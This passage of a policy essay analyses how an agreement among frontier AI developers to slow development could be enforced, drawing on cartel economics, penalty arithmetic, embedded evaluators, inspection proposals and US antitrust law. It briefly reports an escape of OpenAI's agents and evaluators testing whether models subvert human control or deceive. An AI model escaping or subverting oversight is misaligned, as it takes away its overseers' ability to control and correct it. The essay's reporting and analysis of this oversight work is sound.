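The temptation to cheat can also rise suddenly. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) argues that collusion is harder when demand is high. With a discount factor of 0.8, a firm that cheats in the basic game gains 2 now and loses 8 in future payoffs. If this month's payoffs are five times as large as usual, cheating gains 10, but the future loss is still 8 because the punishment falls in ordinary months. A cartel can hold together by lowering its price during the boom, which leaves less to gain from undercutting it. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for the theory in price wars among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, which happened when demand was high.

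The equivalent for AI developers would be a breakthrough that made a month of research unusually productive. To last through it, a self-enforcing slowdown would have to become looser just when most people would want it to be stricter. A permanent increase in the stakes would threaten the agreement less, because it would also increase the punishment.

More firms usually make collusion harder. In a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, n firms can sustain a high price only if the discount factor is at least (n − 1)/n. That threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. It rises because each member's share of the cartel's profit shrinks as firms are added, while a firm that cheats can still take the whole market. The same reasoning applies to AI if one firm that races can overtake all the others at once.

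Unequal firms need different amounts of patience to keep an agreement, and it fails if any one of them has too little. Suppose a race would give the leader 1.8 a month and the follower 0.2, instead of 1 each. The leader would lose less from retaliation, so it needs a discount factor of at least 0.625 to keep the agreement, while the follower needs only 0.42. If both have 0.6, the leader cheats. The firms could prevent this by letting the leader keep more of its lead. If the agreement gave the leader 3.2 and the follower 2.8, a discount factor of 0.6 would be enough for both.

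### Forgiving a breach

A threat to race for ever is also hard to believe. Once A has cheated, both firms get 1 a month from racing and could get 3 by returning to the agreement, so if A offers to start again, B does better by accepting. If A expects B to accept, it can cheat for a month, get 5 and go straight back to 3.

One remedy is to make A hold back for a month after it cheats, while B races, and then have both return to the agreement. B gets 5 in that month, so it has no reason to cancel the punishment. A gains 2 by cheating and loses 3 a month later, so cheating leaves it no better off if the discount factor is at least two-thirds. A would also accept the punishment, because refusing would only delay its return to 3 a month. But this works badly if a month of racing could decide the contest, since A would be giving B a chance to win unopposed.

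In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (2014), Cooper and Kühn tested whether the chance to forgive cheating destroys collusion. Pairs of participants set prices in two periods. They could sustain high prices in the first period only if both expected any cheating to be followed by low prices in the second. In theory, players who can talk between the periods should always agree to forgive, so the threat of low prices is empty and they have no reason to keep prices high in the first period.

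The participants colluded more when they could talk between periods, even though they often forgave cheating and the financial punishments were weaker than in any other version with communication. Players who had been cheated used the chat to reproach the cheat, frequently and "with great enthusiasm". Scolding was free and seems to have worked as a punishment. It is doubtful how far this applies to companies with billions of dollars at stake, although the executives and researchers who run them care about their reputations with one another.

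What participants said before the game also affected whether they colluded. When they could only announce that they meant to charge a high price, collusion rose briefly and then collapsed. When they could talk freely, sending a threat harsh enough to make cheating unprofitable lowered a player's own probability of cheating by 40 per cent, and receiving one lowered it by 26 per cent. Promises to behave well reduced cheating by 19 per cent among the players who made them, but not among those who received them. This suggests that developers would do better to state exactly how they would respond to a breach than to repeat that they support pacing.

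### How long cartels last

Real cartels show that agreements can last without a court to enforce them. The US Department of Justice prosecuted more than 500 cartels between 1961 and 2013, according to *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015). An earlier review, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many broke up within a year, but others lasted five to ten years, and some lasted decades.

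Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) covers 81 international cartels that the United States or the European Union had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven and a range from one to 29.

| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation that grew out of another case | 13 | 8.8 |
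| A customer's complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| Other investigations, including those begun by whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member confessed in return for leniency | 17 | 10.3 |
| Producers outside the cartel grew | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Only six of the 81 cartels ended mainly because of cheating. Cheating was common in cartels that survived, where members often tolerated it if it was minor. Outside competition could do more damage. Members abandoned the vitamin B6 cartel after Chinese producers' share of the world market rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993.

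These figures probably make cartels look more durable than they are. Authorities may never detect a conspiracy that collapses after a few months, and a cartel can meet for years without much effect on prices.

Members of almost all the cartels faced the threat of retaliation, but only 19 per cent of the cartels carried it out, and those that did were about four times as likely as the rest to collapse in a given year. (The calculation counts confessions as collapses but excludes cartels that investigators broke up.) Punishment may not have caused the collapses, since members who are already quarrelling have more reason to punish each other. But the pattern is a reason to be wary of an agreement that would need frequent retaliation to survive.

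A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members when sales departed from the plan, and these were about a seventh as likely to collapse as the others. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer ahead of its quota had to "slow down" so that the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it bought vitamins from them. AI developers could use a similar rule, under which a company that released a model two weeks early could wait two extra weeks before its next release. This would make up for the breach without starting a race.

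The evidence supports some parts of the theory better than others. A cartel was about 3.4 times as likely to collapse if one of its members earned too little to cover its interest payments, which fits the idea that impatient firms are less likely to keep an agreement. A developer that is running out of money might be equally hard to restrain, because it may not survive long enough to suffer from retaliation. But booms and recessions had no clear effect, and neither did the number of members. Some large cartels relied on trade associations, which may have made it easier to coordinate many firms. The sample also leaves out industries with too many firms to form a cartel.

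Laboratory markets avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the number of sellers. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, put 168 students in markets of two, four, six or eight sellers. The seller with the lowest price got all the customers. Each part of the experiment was to last at least 20 rounds, and from then on there was a five in six chance of another round after each one. In one part, participants could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting their prices.

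Talking raised profits in markets of every size, even though participants weren't bound by what they said. Smaller groups colluded more easily whether or not they could talk, but talking added most to profits in medium-sized markets. Groups that had talked also kept colluding after the experimenters switched off the chat. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* found that participants were less explicit about fixing prices when they could be punished for it, and that prices were lower when talk was less explicit. Competition law may also weaken an agreement between AI developers if it makes them speak vaguely about the pace of development.

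### What cartels can teach about a slowdown

Cartels and AI slowdowns can both pose a prisoner's dilemma, and they usually involve a few important firms. The history of cartels suggests that such agreements can last longer than a few weeks.

An AI slowdown differs from a price-fixing cartel in ways that mostly make it harder to sustain. A company that secretly cuts its prices wins some customers for a few months, but its rivals can still punish it. A developer that secretly breaks a slowdown might gain a technology that puts it beyond their retaliation. The developer's breach is also easier to hide, because it can train a model and use it in its own research without telling anyone outside. A company has to tell its customers about a lower price, and some of them will pass the news on.

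Cartel members also see the benefit of their agreement every month in higher profits. The main benefit of a slowdown is a lower chance of disaster, which doesn't appear in a company's accounts. After a year without a disaster, managers who doubted the danger might conclude that they had given up revenue for nothing.

A slowdown has a large advantage over a cartel because governments could support it. Official investigations broke up 49 of the 81 cartels, and leniency programmes rewarded confessions in 17 more. If a government approved a slowdown, its investigators could look for companies that broke the agreement instead of those that kept it.

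### Slowing down in steps

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a gradual agreement on release dates. Developers would first delay their next frontier model by, say, two weeks. The minimum interval between one company's releases would then grow by two weeks after each release, up to perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Developers would use the extra time for safety tests and outside review. If one developer broke the agreement, the others could shorten their intervals again.

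This design suits the theory of retaliation well in some respects. Everyone can see when a company releases a model, so its rivals could respond quickly, perhaps with finished models they already have waiting. A small first step gives companies little to gain by cheating and lets them learn at little risk whether their rivals keep their word.

The threat of shorter intervals is also milder and more believable than the threat of racing for ever, but whether it deters cheating depends on how quickly the firms respond. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.8, the threat of permanently giving up a quarter of the full slowdown is just enough to sustain the full slowdown if the firms respond to a breach after one month. If they need four months to notice, it can sustain only 42 per cent of the full slowdown, compared with 69 per cent for the threat of all-out racing.

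The design is weaker when the intervals are near their maximum length, because a company then gains more from releasing early. A company that intended to cheat could comply while the intervals were short and defect once they were long. Companies are also likely to dispute whether a new version counts as a frontier release or a minor update, and each dispute could shorten the intervals for everyone even if nobody had cheated. If several companies then released the models they had been holding back, the public would be exposed to many new systems at once, before their safety tests were finished.

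A more serious weakness is that companies could keep training new models and using them in their own research, as they could under any limit on releases. Longer intervals between releases would mainly give outsiders more time to prepare for each one.

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers pause when tests reveal danger, instead of on scheduled dates. If a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop training and releasing it and similar models, and other developers would pause work on similar models too. But a company that tests honestly risks having to stop its own work, so it has a reason to test badly or hide a failure. Rivals cannot retaliate if they never hear about the failure, and in the scheme's basic version nobody checks. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers or giving an auditor the right to see documents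 and interview staff.

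## Detecting and penalising violations

Outside penalties could hold a slowdown together where the threat of retaliation is too weak. How large they must be depends on how likely inspectors are to catch a cheat. Suppose a developer would gain g by secretly breaking an agreement. Inspectors catch it with probability p, and it then loses the gain and pays a penalty, F. Its expected profit from cheating is

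(1 − p) × g − p × F

Cheating does not pay if this is zero or less, which requires p to be at least g/(g + F).

A developer might keep part of its gain even after being caught, because researchers can't unlearn what a forbidden training run taught them. If it kept the whole gain, deterring it would require a detection probability p of at least g/F, which is impossible if the penalty F is smaller than the gain g. The table shows the detection probability needed to deter a developer that would gain $10 billion.

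| Penalty | If a caught cheat loses its gain | If it keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 99.99% | Impossible |
| $1.5 billion | 87% | Impossible |
| $90 billion | 10% | 11% |

The first two penalties are close to what existing laws allow. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion. A developer would need $3 trillion in revenue for 3 per cent to reach $90 billion. Neither law limits the pace of development, so a slowdown would need its own penalties. The fines legislators have chosen so far would deter a breach worth $10 billion only if detection were very likely.

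Raising the fine works only up to the value of the company. A developer worth $30 billion can't pay $90 billion, and the law does not normally make shareholders pay a company's debts. It can lose at most $30 billion, so the required probability is 25 per cent, not 10. For a developer worth $1 billion, it is 91 per cent. The companies closest to failure are therefore the hardest to deter with fines, and they may also be the most tempted to gamble.

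Inspectors also have to prove what they find. If they notice 90 per cent of violations but can prove only half of those, p is 45 per cent, and the penalty for a breach worth $10 billion has to be at least $12.2 billion. But F includes the staff and customers a company would lose if people learnt it had cheated, so the total penalty can be much larger than the fine.

### What inspectors can see

The value of p depends on what the agreement limits. The times in this table are rough estimates.

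| What the agreement limits | How outsiders could check | How quickly | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Look at what the company sells | The same day | None |
| Computing power | Chip makers' sales records, satellite images, electricity use | Weeks or months | How many chips a company has, and where |
| Training runs | The company's records of how it uses its chips | Days | The size and timing of runs, and some methods |
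| Staff work | Code, messages, work logs and interviews | Days or weeks | Almost everything |
| Algorithmic progress | Tests of successive models, with data on chips, staff and methods | Months | The methods that give the company its lead |

Releases are the easiest to check, but limiting them does not limit research. A rival can count a company's chips to learn what it could train, but still won't know what it is training. Algorithmic progress, or getting more capability from the same computing power, is the hardest to measure. It matters a great deal because it makes any fixed limit on computing power looser over time.

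METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California that evaluates frontier models, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On one benchmark, it estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate using Anthropic's models and 1.4 times using models from all developers.

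If an agreement had capped progress at 1.5 times the old rate, Anthropic would have violated it by one of these measures and complied by the other. Even though METR had spent eleven weeks inside the company, a court could hardly impose a fine of billions of dollars on such conflicting evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, sees a similar problem with safety standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could test. This is a reason to prefer cruder rules that are easier to check. For example, Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research is a mild limit, but someone with access to the company's logs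 could probably tell whether the company had complied.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. Outsiders used to mostly test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July escape of OpenAI's agents, because it arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only company staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on the company's procedures, which nobody can test from outside.

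METR's work at Anthropic is the most developed example. Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For the study of Anthropic's pace, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

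METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. These terms are better than those of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the right to block that review entirely, though it removed nothing. Anthropic can still redact information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls within them.

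METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. This is plausible, and a slowdown would hardly benefit if inspectors revealed the leading developer's methods to every laboratory. But the redactions leave rivals to rely on METR's word instead of the evidence. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

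The arrangement has already revealed information missing from Anthropic's public statements. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). METR probably would not have published either finding if it only wanted to please Anthropic.

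On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. A short delay may be justified while a company fixes a dangerous fault. But in a slowdown, it would also give a company that had broken its promise to slow down more time to benefit before its rivals found out.

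| Evaluator | What it examines | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from frontier models, including how far AI speeds up research | Anthropic can redact information in agreed categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what staff tell it |
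| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If it refuses to confirm something its staff told Apollo, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Asking OpenAI to confirm what staff say protects it from rumours, but also makes staff less useful as a source about a secret breach.

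Transluce, another non-profit, sets out its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks of access from early December, without pay. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about internal models. That ban would matter most in a slowdown, because those are the models a developer would use to race in secret. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's directors would learn of a problem with such a model, but Anthropic and Google would not.

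Altman promised evaluators like Anthropic's, but OpenAI has not yet delivered them. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. However, OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

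The four assessments at OpenAI also mainly examine whether its models behave safely. They could reveal a broken safety promise, but checking compliance with a limit on the speed of AI development would need something closer to METR's study of Anthropic, repeated often at every company in the agreement.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison holds for access, since both sit among the employees, see records that outsiders can't, and can ask questions before a problem becomes public.

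But a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. American regulators can also fine a bank, order it to stop a practice, remove its managers and, as a last resort, close it. Karpf argues that monitoring doesn't work without this kind of power behind it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) similarly objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

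An evaluator such as METR can increase the chance that a violation is detected, but it cannot take away the gain from cheating or impose a fine. Suppose a developer gains $10 billion by breaking an agreement to slow down, and the bad publicity costs it $2 billion in lost staff and customers. If nobody can make it give up the gain, it comes out $8 billion ahead even if METR catches it every time.

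Publicity is still a penalty, and METR may be better placed to impose it than a bank examiner, because METR publishes its conclusions while examiners' reports are confidential. Legal powers also achieve little if officials don't use them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

The critics also doubt that METR is independent. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have to withdraw. Karpf expects that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the engineers beside them will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The comparison is unfair in one respect,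 since Enron paid Andersen and Anthropic does not pay METR, but the hope of a future job can also influence an evaluator. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, the usual remedies for this.

A government could fix most of these weaknesses if it required companies to admit evaluators, chose or paid the evaluators itself, and acted on their reports. Anthropic has said that by 15 December it will propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent. A proposal that let companies dismiss evaluators they disliked would not resolve the main objection.

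### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes the most ambitious proposal, which it calls *whole-lab inspection*. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to frontier developers in both countries. They could read, but not change, staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. Inspectors could use AI systems to search them for possible violations, then question staff and visit data centres. To check for undeclared projects, they would compare the chips in use at known sites with chip makers' records, and look at satellite images and electricity use.

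With this much access, inspectors could enforce rules about how a company does its research as well as how many chips it uses. They could start by checking whether AI systems were using the largest computing jobs to develop better AI. They could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or stop them from starting training runs on their own. They could restrict post-training, the later stage of training that builds particular skills, by allowing work on safety or medicine but not on general capabilities.

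People disagree about whether monitoring can start now. Sceptics expect governments to refuse inspections that would expose trade secrets, and would prefer technical tools that confirm how a company is using its chips without revealing anything else. But those tools are not yet reliable against a government determined to evade them, so sceptics think an international slowdown may have to wait for years of research.

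AI Frontiers replies that human inspectors can check compliance without new technology, as American and Russian inspectors did by counting warheads at each other's bases. It also argues that inspection would expose few additional secrets, because AI companies' secrets already leak when staff change jobs, researchers publish, or foreign governments spy.

The reply about secrets is only partly convincing. Suppose a leading developer's methods are worth $20 billion to it, and half of that value would leak within a year anyway. Handing everything to inspectors would still cost it the other $10 billion, while a developer that is behind might gain from the exchange. The precedent is also imperfect, because inspectors who read a laboratory's code and messages learn how to build its models, whereas inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build them.

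But the sceptics' standard may be too high. By the inspection condition, an agreement with severe penalties can work with imperfect detection, and one year of moderately reliable inspection may be better than waiting several years for a system that nobody can cheat. AI Frontiers suggests that governments use the time gained by human inspection to develop better tools. How much an agreement needs those tools at the start depends mainly on whether the leading country values the slowdown more than the secrets it would give up.

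A country could also try the method at home. Inspectors working for its government and bound to secrecy would expose much less to a foreign rival, and they could learn which records are useful before anyone negotiated a treaty.

### Penalties other than fines

A *stop order* forbids a company to continue a training run or to use a model. It takes away at least part of the gain from a violation, and it works even against a company with no cash. If each month without training costs a developer $2 billion, a five-month stop is a $10 billion penalty, enough to deter a $10 billion breach if detection is at least 50 per cent likely. But if an honest developer has a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly receiving that order, it expects to lose $500 million a year by joining the agreement. An order in June 2026 deprived Anthropic of the use of its best models for 18 days, so developers have reason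 to ask who could issue a stop order and how quickly they could appeal.

*Withdrawing a licence* goes further, because the company may no longer train frontier models at all. A company worth $500 billion could lose so much that, in theory, a 2 per cent chance of detection would deter a breach worth $10 billion to it. But a government may be reluctant to withdraw the licence if it depends on the company's models and millions of people own its shares. If the developer sees only a one in 50 chance that the government would carry out the threat, the expected penalty once a breach is detected falls to $10 billion, and the required detection probability rises to 100 per cent. A smaller penalty can deter just as well if officials are certain to impose it.

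*Liability* makes a developer pay the people it harms. This gives victims and their lawyers a reason to look for evidence, so enforcement doesn't rely entirely on inspectors. But a developer that breaks a slowdown without causing an accident may owe nothing, and one that causes a catastrophe could not pay for the damage. Amodei therefore thinks liability is not enough alone and wants regulation as well. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that a company's incentives under liability law don't match the harm it could do.

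*Money posted in advance* avoids the problems of bankruptcy and delay because a third party already holds it. American coal companies, for example, must provide a financial guarantee before they mine, so that the state can restore the land if they don't. Each developer in a slowdown could similarly deposit $10 billion and forfeit it if an arbiter found that it had cheated. If a developer that was caught also lost whatever it had gained by cheating, the deposit would deter a breach worth $10 billion when the chance of detection was at least 50 per cent, or one worth $5 billion when it was at least 33 per cent.

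The deposit costs money even for a company that keeps its word. If the $10 billion earns 4 per cent in safe bonds and the company could have earned 8 per cent elsewhere, it loses $400 million a year. The deposit would also keep out a newcomer that could not raise $10 billion, just as a large fixed compliance cost does. Making the deposit proportional to a company's computing power would reduce this problem, and the largest deposits would still usually come from the developers with the most to gain from cheating, since they usually have the most chips.

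The parties would also have to agree on the arbiter. If releasing a deposit required every company's consent, the deposit would be useless, because the cheat would refuse. An arbiter that one company could influence would be worse than none, because that company's rivals could lose billions without having done anything wrong. Deposits therefore work better for rules that inspectors can check easily, such as a ban on training above a certain amount of computing power, than for limits on something as hard to measure as the rate of progress.

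A stop order and a deposit work well together. The order prevents a company that cheats from using what it gained, and the deposit pays out even if the company collapses. A fine can then be fairly small.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has none of these penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring of those controls, independent outside audits and supervision by the board.

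Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* calls the Accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, as Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so no court can fine a company for ignoring it. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation.

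The Accord has probably already helped bring evaluators into the companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI both mentioned it when they announced theirs. But a company can hire an auditor and give it little access, and an auditor that finds a serious problem can't order the company to fix it.

The government could still put pressure on a company that ignored the Accord, because it buys AI systems, controls exports and can investigate companies that mislead consumers or investors. But none of these powers depends on the Accord, so officials could use them against a company that kept its promises or overlook one that broke them. A developer therefore cannot be confident that the government would penalise a rival for breaking the Accord.

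## Competition law and agreements between rivals

The companies could try to set the missing penalties themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could sign a contract to slow down, appoint an auditor and agree on how much a company would pay for breaking it. But competition law (called antitrust law in the US) may forbid that contract, and if it does, no court will enforce it.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

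Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, or in themselves, and the court hears no justification for them.

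In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Felstead (2026) points out that a coordinated pause could count as a restriction of output, because rivals would be promising one another not to build or sell new models. A court that took this view would rule the pause illegal without considering whether it made anyone safer.

Companies that break competition law can face criminal fines and their executives can go to prison, though prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for secret cartels. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes a year's subscription worth 5 per cent less. Each subscriber loses $12, for a total of $120 million, so the companies would owe $360 million.

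Courts also won't enforce an illegal bargain, because doing so would help carry out what the law forbids. For this reason, the Supreme Court refused in 1909 to let a wallpaper cartel collect a debt from a customer. If A broke an illegal slowdown contract, B could not sue for damages, and a judge would be unlikely to order a third party to hand over A's deposit. Schelling counted the "right" to be sued as a privilege because it lets a company make promises that others rely on, and developers may lack that privilege for a promise to slow down.

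Legal risk can even undermine restraint that needs no contract. In a stag hunt, for example, each firm might get 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone and 1 if both race. If joint restraint brings each firm an expected legal cost of 1.5, its payoff falls to 1.5, which is less than the 2 from racing alone, and the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The carmakers and the engineers

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution controls. The companies had presented their agreement to share research and patents as cooperation in the public interest. The department alleged that they had also agreed that none would fit a new device before the others. In 1964 the carmakers had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices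 from independent manufacturers, the carmakers found that they could fit the controls a year earlier.

The carmakers settled that autumn without a trial or any admission of guilt, so the case is a weak legal precedent. It does show that officials can treat an agreement about the pace of innovation as a restraint of trade, even if nobody fixes a price. But competition between carmakers would have served the public by bringing cleaner cars sooner, whereas AI developers argue that competition makes their products more dangerous.

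The Supreme Court rejected an argument of that kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from competing on price. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good, and that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

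A slowdown agreement could therefore fail even under the rule of reason, because the court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. Felstead thinks a court might be more generous to AI developers, since the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not their customers. The developers could also argue that slower work gives customers a safer product, which is a claim about the product rather than about competition. They would then have to explain why one company could not offer the safer product on its own.

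### Four arrangements

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines several ways developers might cooperate. The legal risk varies greatly from one way to another.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment in the United States | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Rule of reason, and probably lawful | Exchanging release dates, prices or product plans |
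| Common testing standards | Rule of reason, and probably lawful | Rules that shut out a competitor, or a joint promise not to release |
| A pause after a dangerous test result | Depends on who promises what to whom | A direct contract between developers |
| An agreed limit on speed | Probably illegal in itself | No specific danger to justify it |

Developers already share some safety findings. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but a company that tests a rival's next model may also learn how good it is and when it will be released.

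Competitors often cooperate by setting common standards, but they can abuse the process. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to vote at a standards association's annual meeting and narrowly kept plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to this conduct. AI companies would face less antitrust risk if a standard specified how to test a model and left each company to decide what to do about the result.

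Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* scheme goes further, because one developer's failed test also stops other companies from working on similar models or publishing related research until the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which Felstead assesses separately:

- If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
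- If the developers sign a contract with one another, a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output.
- If each developer instead signs with the same outside auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, especially if the tests leave the auditor no discretion. But one company's failure would still reduce another's output.
- If the law requires the pause, obeying it does not break antitrust law.

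Companies that agreed on a speed limit could not even point to a failed test to justify it. If they promised one another to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, they would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Their best argument might be that judges hesitate to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, or to products that could not exist without cooperation. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because sports teams have to agree on rules before they can play, but it still found the limits unlawful. The comparison with sport would not help AI companies much, because they can make models without agreeing on a pace.

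Felstead argues that the features that would make a pause work also make an illegal agreement easier to prove. A vague understanding leaves little evidence, but it doesn't reassure developers that their rivals will comply. A contract with notification, inspections and penalties solves this commitment problem but gives a plaintiff the terms in writing.

Companies can lawfully watch and respond to one another as long as they have no agreement. If Anthropic delays a model and OpenAI independently decides to do the same, neither breaks section 1 of the Sherman Act. Some restraint is therefore possible, because each company knows its rivals may retaliate if it speeds up. But experiments on collusion found that coordination is much easier when participants can talk, and talking creates the legal risk.

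### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement, and hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

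The subscribers' bills have not gone up, but they argue that they pay for future improvements as well as today's model, so slower improvement gives them less for the same money. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the subscribers concede in their complaint that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product, because development takes months. They argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release products. A change in incentives may be enough to ask for a court order, but it makes damages hard to calculate.

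The complaint relies almost entirely on public evidence. It cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. It also cites the employees' statement of July 2026, a working group that it says has met regularly since then, and remarks on 15 September by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane. Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

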